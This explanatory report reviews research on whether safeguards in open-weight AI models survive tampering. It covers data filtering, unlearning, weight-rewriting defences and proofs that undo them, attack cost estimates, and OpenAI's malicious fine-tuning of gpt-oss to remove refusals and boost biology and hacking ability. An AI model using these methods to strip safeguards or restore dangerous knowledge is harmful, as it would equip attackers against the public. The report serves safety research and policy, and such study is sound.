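The filter might have lowered the biology scores only by removing practice at multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 exam questions from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points in biology, so the gap between them remained. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge of biology, not just practice at the format.

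O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them twice on the 24,453 documents, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing knowledge explains this result.

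The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Tse and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. An attacker who can restore an ability with any text doesn't need to find or understand dangerous material. With filtering, the attacker at least has to supply relevant material.

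O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen the effect by teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the 24,453 documents to include errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the rewritten documents to the final stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn during an attack, but it often raised their exam scores before any attack. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

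Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Other teams filtered toxic writing out of training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the resulting models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. They suggest that a filter can remove scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without any specialist facts.

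### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the computer, software and skill to run thousands, and each extra step costs very little. The attack in their experiment took about 17 hours on two chips. If compute were the attacker's only expense, the attack would still be cheap after a tenfold increase in cost.

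O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main expense may be the data. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their documents and exams. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that assembling good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and also take a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to get than a harmless stand-in, and an attacker with the expertise to check it would have less need of the model.

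The argument is plausible but rests on very little evidence. The $200,000 paid for thousands of exam questions as well as documents, and for material on chemistry and computer security as well as biology. It also bought a careful research dataset, and an attacker might manage with something much rougher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset affects how well an attack works. Repeating the attack with smaller and worse collections of text could measure this, but their experiment used only one. The argument is weaker still if attackers share their data, because only the first attacker has to assemble it.

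### Supplying the knowledge when the model is in use

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous knowledge given to it in a document or search result.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. An expert should know the answers, while a layperson should find the questions hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, even when combined with filtering, because it interferes with how the model handles dangerous text from any source. But when they fine-tuned the models and also gave them the summaries, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

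This is a serious limit, although the experiment doesn't show how serious. Each summary contained the answer, so the models mainly had to read it. Someone planning an attack would have to find the right documents among thousands, notice what they leave out and decide which to believe. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could read the results without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is probably more true of their small models than of the best current ones, which can search and combine many sources.

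Unlearning has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues say that even successful unlearning appears insufficient in models that are good at learning from text in the prompt. Since larger models tend to be better at this, removing knowledge may protect less as models improve, even if it becomes harder to train the knowledge back in. A rule based only on the cost of fine-tuning would not account for this.

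### Filtering in models of proteins

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological sequence models, which learn from gene or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Scientists use them to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, and developers usually release the weights. The developers of two prominent models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

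The results have been mixed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. An earlier team found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing data improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to suppress. But that team had no matching model trained on unfiltered data, so it couldn't tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored.

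Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained matched models with and without data filtering. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

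Filtering mainly weakened the models' predictions for viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. When the researchers scaled the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss on one test, while some other families showed almost no loss.

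Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. The amount of computing rose steeply with size, though, and the largest model needed at least three times as much as the next largest. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is a big extrapolation, because they tested only five sizes of one design and trained each size only once per filter.

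The data-cost argument is much weaker here because most of the relevant data is public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left the expense of finding suitable sequences out of their estimate. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the rest, so a model needs data on a particular family to do well on it. Restricting access to newly collected data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore work better than filtering a model's training data while the same data stays public.

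These tests also provide little evidence about actual danger. The researchers measured how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, and they note that no benchmark yet links such scores to the risk of harm.

### New defences in autumn 2026

Two defences from autumn 2026 try to make knowledge harder to learn, rather than only removing it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that unlearning fails because most methods suppress certain answers without controlling how the model will respond to further training.

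Li and colleagues took a small model that had never seen any facts about 20 fictional authors and applied several unlearning methods to suppress what it would say about them. They then trained the model on a different set of facts about the same authors. On a scale of 0 to 1, this training raised a measure of how readily the model could reproduce the new facts from 0.03 to 0.26 for one unlearning method and from 0.11 to 0.33 for another. A low score at release was therefore a poor guide to how much the model would learn later.

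Li and colleagues' own method trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and records which internal units change most. It then pushes those units in the original model into a range where further training hardly affects them. The researchers report that the method resists relearning better than earlier unlearning methods. TAR's designers also reported strong results, so the new method needs testing by people who didn't design it.

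Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during the original training. They first removed medical documents from the training collection, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They attacked the finished models by training them on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as a matching unfiltered model did.

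| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The figures are in millions of tokens of medical text, and a higher number means a stronger defence. In the largest model, suppression made the attacker do about 20 times as much work as filtering alone did. Suppression had little effect on general abilities, although the models got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Its advantage grew with model size, while filtering alone became no stronger. In the protein models, however, larger models needed more data to recover the filtered knowledge, so it is unclear whether filtering will protect large models better than small ones.

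Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every defence eventually failed, and that 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what the largest model processed in its original training. They tested only one field, with models far smaller than those that worry governments.

Their results also differ greatly from those of O'Brien and colleagues. At 33,000 tokens a step, 2.09 million tokens is about 64 steps, and the 0.10 million that undid filtering alone is about 3, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model may quickly learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and so predict them well, long before it can answer exam questions about their content. At the end of a longer attack by Glarou and Jaggi, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions, although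 it had long since caught up with its twin at predicting papers. A release rule that required recovery to take a minimum number of steps or tokens would therefore also have to specify how to test whether the knowledge is back.

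## What theory says about how high and how lasting a cost barrier can be

An experiment measures what it costs to undo a safeguard at the time of the test. Published weights stay available for years, while computing gets cheaper and attackers find better methods. A developer who relies on cost as a barrier therefore needs to know how fast that cost will fall, and would ideally have proof that no attack can cost less than some minimum.

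### How long a barrier lasts

The essay that compared a safeguard to a tamper-proof clock calculates how expensive an attack must be today to remain expensive in three years. It starts from the filtered models of about 7 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance*, which the essay's author considered the most durable so far, and puts the computing cost of the full 10,000-step attack on them at about $200.

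That figure may be a little high. The attack used two chips for about 17 hours. In mid-October, Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, was renting for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the researchers' chips were similar, the attack would now cost between $90 and $120.

The essay uses two rates of decline. Hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to reach a given ability about threefold each year, so the two together make it 4.2 times cheaper. If an attack costs *C* today and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must therefore cost:

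- $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, if only hardware improves
- $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000, if algorithms improve too.

The $200 attack would have to cost about 140 times as much to meet the lower figure and 3,700 times as much to meet the higher one. By the same formula, each tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 years of protection at the slower rate, but only 1.6 years at the faster one.

The faster rate doesn't fit this use very well because it describes how much less computing a developer needs to train a new model to a given ability. Someone attacking a released model has to work with the size and design its developer chose, so many improvements in model design don't help. The attacker does benefit from cheaper hardware and better fine-tuning methods. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes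 one method that adjusts about a ten-thousandth as many parameters with similar results, and another that cuts the memory needed 15-fold. The cost of tampering has therefore probably fallen faster than hardware prices alone, but nobody has measured how much faster.

The $200 also leaves out the attacker's data and skill, which may get cheaper too. The essay expects AI agents to take over much of the engineering, so an attacker could buy the skill instead of learning it. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI-written text could make specialised training data cheaper, although researchers disagreed in 2023 about how well such text worked. Even a $10,000 software cost is unlikely to stop someone who can pay to produce a biological weapon. The essay allows three years for putting other defences in place, but leaves open whether that is long enough.

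### Whether larger models are harder to unlock

The models that worry governments are much larger than 7 billion parameters. The essay estimates the cost of undoing a safeguard on a larger model with this formula:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N*/*N*₀)^*k*

Here *C*₀ is the known cost for a model with *N*₀ parameters, and *C* is the cost for one with *N* parameters. The exponent *k* describes how quickly the cost grows with size. One training step on a model ten times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing, so *k* is 1 if the attack needs the same number of steps at every size. It is higher if larger models take more steps and lower if they take fewer.

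A model with 70 billion parameters is ten times the size of the one whose safeguard cost $200 to undo. If *k* is 1, undoing the larger model's safeguard costs $200 × 10, or $2,000. If *k* is 2, it costs $20,000. To reach the $27,000 needed for three years of protection, *k* must be about 2.1, and to reach $740,000 it must be about 3.6. For a model with 700 billion parameters, *k* must be about 1.1 to reach the lower figure and 1.8 to reach the higher one.

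The essay gives two reasons to fear that *k* is below 1. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and they may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. Its author knew of no measurements, but Glarou and Jaggi's results for their medical models allow a rough estimate. As their models grew about ninefold, the text needed to undo filtering without active suppression fell by about a quarter. Approximating compute as tokens times parameters gives a *k* of about 0.9. For filtering with active suppression, the text needed grew more than fivefold, which gives a *k* of about 1.8.

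If undoing the safeguard cost $200 at 7 billion parameters and the suppression result held for much larger models, the cost would rise to about $11,500 at 70 billion parameters and $660,000 at 700 billion. With filtering alone, it would be about $1,500 at 70 billion. These figures extrapolate a trend from small models to ones up to 700 times as large, and the original test measured how well models predicted medical papers. But they show how strongly the cost depends on *k*, and that the choice of defence can change *k*.

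### The ceiling set by training from scratch

An attacker has no reason to spend more on undoing a safeguard than on training a comparable model without one, so no safeguard can create a cost barrier higher than the cost of training from scratch. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 proof of concept that reached this limit for one harmful task by making a trained model as hard to adapt to that task as an untrained one.

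An attacker never has to spend more on getting around a safeguard than it would cost to train a new model, and small models are cheap to train. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 chips, or 15,360 chip-hours, which would cost $42,000 to $54,000 at the October prices for an H100. The attack on filtering used 34 chip-hours, about 0.2 percent as much, so in principle a safeguard could be 450 times as expensive to get around. Even such a safeguard would meet only the lower of the essay's two requirements, because the higher one is $740,000.

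The essay's own example is the genome model Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated $10 million to train. If only hardware improves, training such a model will cost more than $100,000 for over 13 years. At the combined rate of 4.2, which does suit this case because a new model can use new designs, the cost falls below $100,000 in 3.2 years and below $10,000 in 4.8. (The essay gives about four and six years.)

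The ceiling on the cost barrier may be even lower. Most of what a general model learns is irrelevant to any one kind of attack, so an attacker might get by with a cheaper, narrower model. But training from scratch takes more skill than fine-tuning, and an attacker whose first attempt fails has to pay again.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

The essay's threefold yearly gain from algorithms is lower than most newer estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines estimates of models' abilities with data on their training, gives a central estimate of six, with a range of one to 50. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood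 driver of AI progress* calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use.

The highest estimate comes from a December 2025 LessWrong forum post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which examined how little computing later models needed to match an ability that an earlier model had already reached. An attacker who wants to copy an existing model is in a similar position. The median was a 16-fold reduction in computing per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for different levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which one reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the reductions look larger. Even so, the reader's own forecast for one level of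 ability implied a reduction of about 13-fold over the following year.

By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. At a very small scale, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in ten years, or 1.35 times a year, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a typical decade. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a gain of 2.23 times a year for large models, but the experiments behind that figure used at most a hundred-thousandth as much computing as those models.

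The table shows how much these disagreements matter. For each estimate, it gives what a model must cost to train today for a similar one to still cost $10,000 to train in three years, assuming hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Training cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small scale | 1.35 | $67,000 |
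| The essay's assumption | 3 | $740,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central figure | 6 | $5.9 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | $27 million |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16 | $112 million |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60 | $5.9 billion |

At $10 million, Evo 2 meets the first three requirements and fails the rest. The calculation cubes the yearly rate, which makes the range so wide that a regulator could justify almost any minimum cost by choosing an estimate from it.

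The high estimates may overstate how quickly dangerous knowledge gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better training data, including text generated by stronger models. A small model can also learn by imitating a larger one, which is called distillation. In one early case, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. But an attacker cannot distil dangerous knowledge if every capable model either lacks it or has working filters that block it.

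Hardware prices don't fall steadily either. The rent for an H100 rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24. Buyers apparently turned to the four-year-old chip because they couldn't get enough newer ones. The increase also raised costs for any attacker renting chips that month, but a shortage can end before safeguards improve.

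The cost of using a finished model has often fallen faster than the cost of training one. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of matching an earlier model's performance fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, with the price falling by a factor of about 24 a year for one mathematics test and three for another. These declines shouldn't be included when calculating how long a safeguard lasts, because a model without dangerous knowledge doesn't gain any by becoming cheaper to run. They matter indirectly because they also make it cheaper to hire AI agents to do the fine-tuning.

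### Paying only once

All these calculations assume that every attacker pays the full price, but once somebody posts a restored model online, everyone else can use it for free. If undoing a safeguard costs $740,000 and a thousand people use the result, the average cost is $740 per person.

A later attacker can choose the easiest of several routes, such as undoing the safeguard, training a new model, downloading a copy in which someone else has already undone the safeguard, or downloading a comparable model that never had it. Making the first route harder doesn't help once either kind of download is available. The essay points out that a safeguard may protect very little if all but one developer adopt it and the remaining one publishes an equally capable model.

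The barrier may fail long before computing gets cheap, because somebody may publish a version of the model with the dangerous knowledge restored. If the chance of that is one in five each year, the chance that nobody has done so after three years is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Making restoration more expensive improves those odds only if it discourages the people who would publish.

Attackers can also pool their money beforehand, so twenty people with $10,000 each could spend $200,000. Chan and colleagues describe methods for training a model across computers in different places. One method took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data centre, despite connections 100 times slower. They also discuss merging models that different people have fine-tuned for different skills, but call this highly speculative for advanced models.

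Whether someone pays for an attack and shares the resulting model depends on motive as well as money. A government that wants a weapon can afford the attack but has little reason to share it. Hobbyists already share models with the refusals removed. Fewer people could restore filtered knowledge, so sharing should be less of a problem for filtering. But one person able to restore the knowledge and willing to share the model would be enough to spare everyone else the cost.

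### Defences that make training slower

If prices are so hard to predict, a developer might look for a safeguard with a mathematical guarantee. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies one promising kind, designed to make any further training of the model extremely slow.

Each step of fine-tuning shifts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. If the loss curves sharply as the weights change, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse, so the attacker must take smaller steps and more of them. Under favourable conditions, the number of steps the best standard method needs grows with the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature makes training about ten times as long.

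The team's method, SpecDef, rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives the same answers but has a much more sharply curved loss. This took under 15 seconds for the smaller gpt-oss model. At a strong enough setting, fine-tuning damaged a protected model before it could learn, while the protection itself changed the model's scores on general tests by no more than a point.

Ten earlier defences did much worse when the team varied the step size. At the largest step size, a model protected by TAR, the method that trains against simulated attacks, scored above 60 percent on the biology exam after an average of 66 steps. A filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* took 126 steps, and an ordinary Llama model took 10. The filtered model took 510 steps at a smaller step size. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 10,000 steps in the original experiment because the attacks were different.

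Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The attacker converts the model into a larger one that behaves identically but is easier to train. If the defence multiplies a key quantity in the weights by a million, an equivalent model twice as large can reduce that factor to a thousand (its square root), and one three times as large can reduce it to a hundred (its cube root). In a test on a small model, making the defence 100 times stronger meant the attacker needed a model about ten times the size of the protected one, up from about four times. At the larger size, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

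The developer therefore can't solve the problem by raising the setting. The researchers conclude that such defences deter only attackers with little skill or computing power, and think the approach is more useful for preventing people from removing safeguards by accident. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

### Why missing knowledge sets no minimum

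The proof covers defences that slow training through the weights. Filtering instead prevents the model from ever training on the dangerous material. In October 2026, a partly different team led by the same researcher examined whether this guarantees that an attack will take a long time.

Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the number of updates an attack needs before the average loss on the harmful task falls to a chosen target. They measure how much a model retains of the harmful data by the mutual information between the two, which is how much someone could learn about the data by examining the model. If the data had no influence on the weights, the mutual information is zero. A guarantee would set a minimum number of updates for recovery when the mutual information is zero.

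One of their examples uses a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its answer to every question. The loss is half the squared distance between θ and the correct answer. The weight starts at 0, and each of four training steps moves it halfway towards the answer in one training example. Three of the training examples are safe and have the answer 0. The other is harmful and has the answer 1 or −1; suppose it is 1.

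If the harmful example comes last, the weight stays at 0 for three steps and then moves to 0.5. If it comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and the safe examples then pull it back to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Both models contain the same information about the harmful example, because the sign of the weight shows whether its answer was 1 or −1. But the loss on that example is 0.125 when it came last and about 0.44 when it came first.

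The attacker now trains on the harmful example, closing a tenth of the remaining distance with each update. Each update therefore multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 12 updates if the harmful example came last in the original training and 18 if it came first. Recovery takes 50% longer in the second case, even though the information is the same in both.

By the same formula, if the developer had filtered out the harmful example, the weight would be 0, the loss would be 0.5 and recovery would take 19 updates. Removing all the information in this way would add one update compared with showing the model the harmful example first.

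A second example shows that there is no general minimum. The model multiplies its input, which is either 1 or −1, by a weight *a*, and the correct answer is the input itself. With *a* set to 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. But the model's structure allows it to learn the answer in one step, because a single update of the right size changes *a* to 1 and makes the model always correct. A large model with a good grasp of ordinary biology might be in a similar position, although these examples can't show whether it is.

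The same paper also shows that rewriting a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing anything it does. An attacker can choose the rewriting, so a guarantee would have to hold for the version that learns fastest. In one run with a very small language model that had undergone unlearning, rewriting the weights cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would take about seven years to make an attack that much cheaper. A new method can do so immediately, and the essay's arithmetic doesn't capture such sudden drops because it assumes that costs fall smoothly.

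### A test on the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one strictly filtered and one unfiltered. They fine-tuned both on questions from the WMDP biology exam and set aside 100 questions to test what the models had learned. They then rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's initial behavior, and repeated the fine-tuning.

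| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With its original weights, the filtered model scored about 10 points lower than the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rewriting its weights closed that gap without more data or training. Although nobody had removed anything from its training data, the slowed-down unfiltered model took 225 updates to reach 60 percent on those questions, compared with 150 for the original filtered model.

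The researchers conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way the weights represent the model. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. It consisted of three runs per model, each with 293 updates of four questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens of scientific text. Such a short test is weak evidence of how filtering holds up in a long attack.

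The comparison is also uneven because the team rewrote the filtered model to learn faster but didn't report doing the same to the unfiltered one. An attacker could speed up both, and the unfiltered model might then learn faster again. By the researchers' own reasoning, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each.

The rewritten filtered model still trailed by 6 points on held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge. That gap is six questions out of 100, and the filtered model's results varied by about 5 points between runs, so it could be a real effect of filtering or just noise. The team also used the full exam, including questions that models can answer without knowing any biology. The original filtered model scored 45.3 percent, about what it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer, so some of the later improvement may come from learning how the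 exam works.

The experiment does show that a change to the weights that takes few resources can move the result by as much as filtering did, at least early in an attack. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly. A useful reply would be to repeat their long attack on both models, with the attacker free to rewrite the weights and tune the settings for each.

The mathematical result doesn't depend on this test, because one counterexample is enough to rule out a universal guarantee. Filtering could still make real models much harder to retrain, and Rosati and colleagues accept in their discussion that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack. To prove that an attack must take some minimum effort, someone would have to prove a limit on how much progress any permitted attack could make at each step, and nobody has done this for a large language model. The February paper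 suggests looking for protection outside training, such as hardware that checks what software it is running or encryption that restricts what a user can compute. Both would limit what people can do with the weights.

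## Tests that give a simulated attacker a fixed budget

Nobody can yet prove that every attack on a published model will require substantial resources, but a developer can test how dangerous an attacker with a given budget could make the model. The developer chooses the simulated attacker's resources, then uses them to make a private copy of the model as dangerous as possible. If the copy stays below a chosen limit, the model passes for that attacker and, presumably, for anyone with fewer resources.

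The experiments on filtered and unlearned models measured how long a safeguard lasts under one kind of attack. A fixed-budget test instead measures what the attacker ends up with, so it can cover anything an attacker might try, including giving the model a web browser or more attempts at a task. Tse and colleagues consider such a test necessary before open release, because testing a model as published shows only the least it can do.

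### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI took this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and called it malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject and a high computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on the test.

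OpenAI assumed that this attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. At October 2026 rental prices for an H100, training the larger gpt-oss model would cost $5.8 million to $7.4 million, so mainly a lack of skill would stop an attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range.

OpenAI first trained away the model's refusals, which left its general abilities intact. It then trained the model further in biology and hacking. For biology, the model had a web browser and learned from a mix of public and private data. OpenAI notes that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

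OpenAI compared the result with results from its closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to account for attackers who get past the public version's refusals.

| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
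| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

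On the long-answer test, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Testing only the published model would therefore be misleading. The altered model did worse than experts, though, at finding errors in procedures. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

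OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets in the training data by about half. To check whether this made a difference, it compared the open model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without the cut, after removing the refusals from both. The two were similar in general ability and in biology, which suggests that the cut had little effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly, and a model may learn nearly as much from half of the biology data as from all of it.

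OpenAI suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But it didn't try this, and it lists restoring the filtered documents among the ways a real attacker might do better than its own team.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately planted weakness to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the altered model's improvement was within the margin of error, and its score stayed below o3's. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole multi-step operation. No model completed any of them without hints.

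Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with the hacking tasks, because the original gpt-oss had never refused them and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

### How the results supported release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" ability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 and only slightly above the open-weight models already available. OpenAI concluded that release would add little risk, and the results "contributed to" its decision to publish.

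The first part of this argument depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly, and the margin was small. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so its best systems were close to the High threshold.

OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and its tools basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. It advises developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. OpenAI expects that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High, and that continuing to release them safely will probably require new methods.

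### What METR's review changed

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. It saw an early draft of the paper with results for o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing METR's advice. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them in total, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

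Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts, so a model's score on it could matter a great deal in deciding whether the model was High. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test, and specified what resources it assumed the attacker had.

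METR also asked what scores would earn a model a High rating, and OpenAI has not published an answer. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the altered gpt-oss came to a High rating.

The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was a good idea or examine attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but attackers could then download a model that had cost far more to improve than they could afford.

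METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions didn't change. METR's review is good evidence that the experiments improved, but much weaker evidence that the release was safe.

### What $36 buys

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (May 2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, mostly from Princeton University, tested what an attacker could do with eight hours on a single H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker had no help from an expert or a stronger model. The team used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and ran it as an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through a task in steps.

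The main test was 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. At first the agent solved 58 percent of them on a single attempt. Spending the $36 budget raised that to above 81 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. The most effective use of the money was to let the agent revise its own instructions after each failure. Allowing more attempts or longer ones also helped. Retraining the model on 33 of its own successful runs improved it too, but tends to need more computing power.

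The biggest gains came when the agent could try a task repeatedly and only one attempt had to succeed. The original score allowed just one attempt, so part of the improvement came from having more chances. An attacker can make repeated attempts on a copy of the target's software, but not on a login page that locks after a few failures. The tasks were also easy by professional standards, and there were only 36 of them, so each one moves the score by almost 3 points.

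Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes everything an attacker could reach by changing the model or the software around it as a bubble around the model. A test of the published version measures only one point in that bubble.

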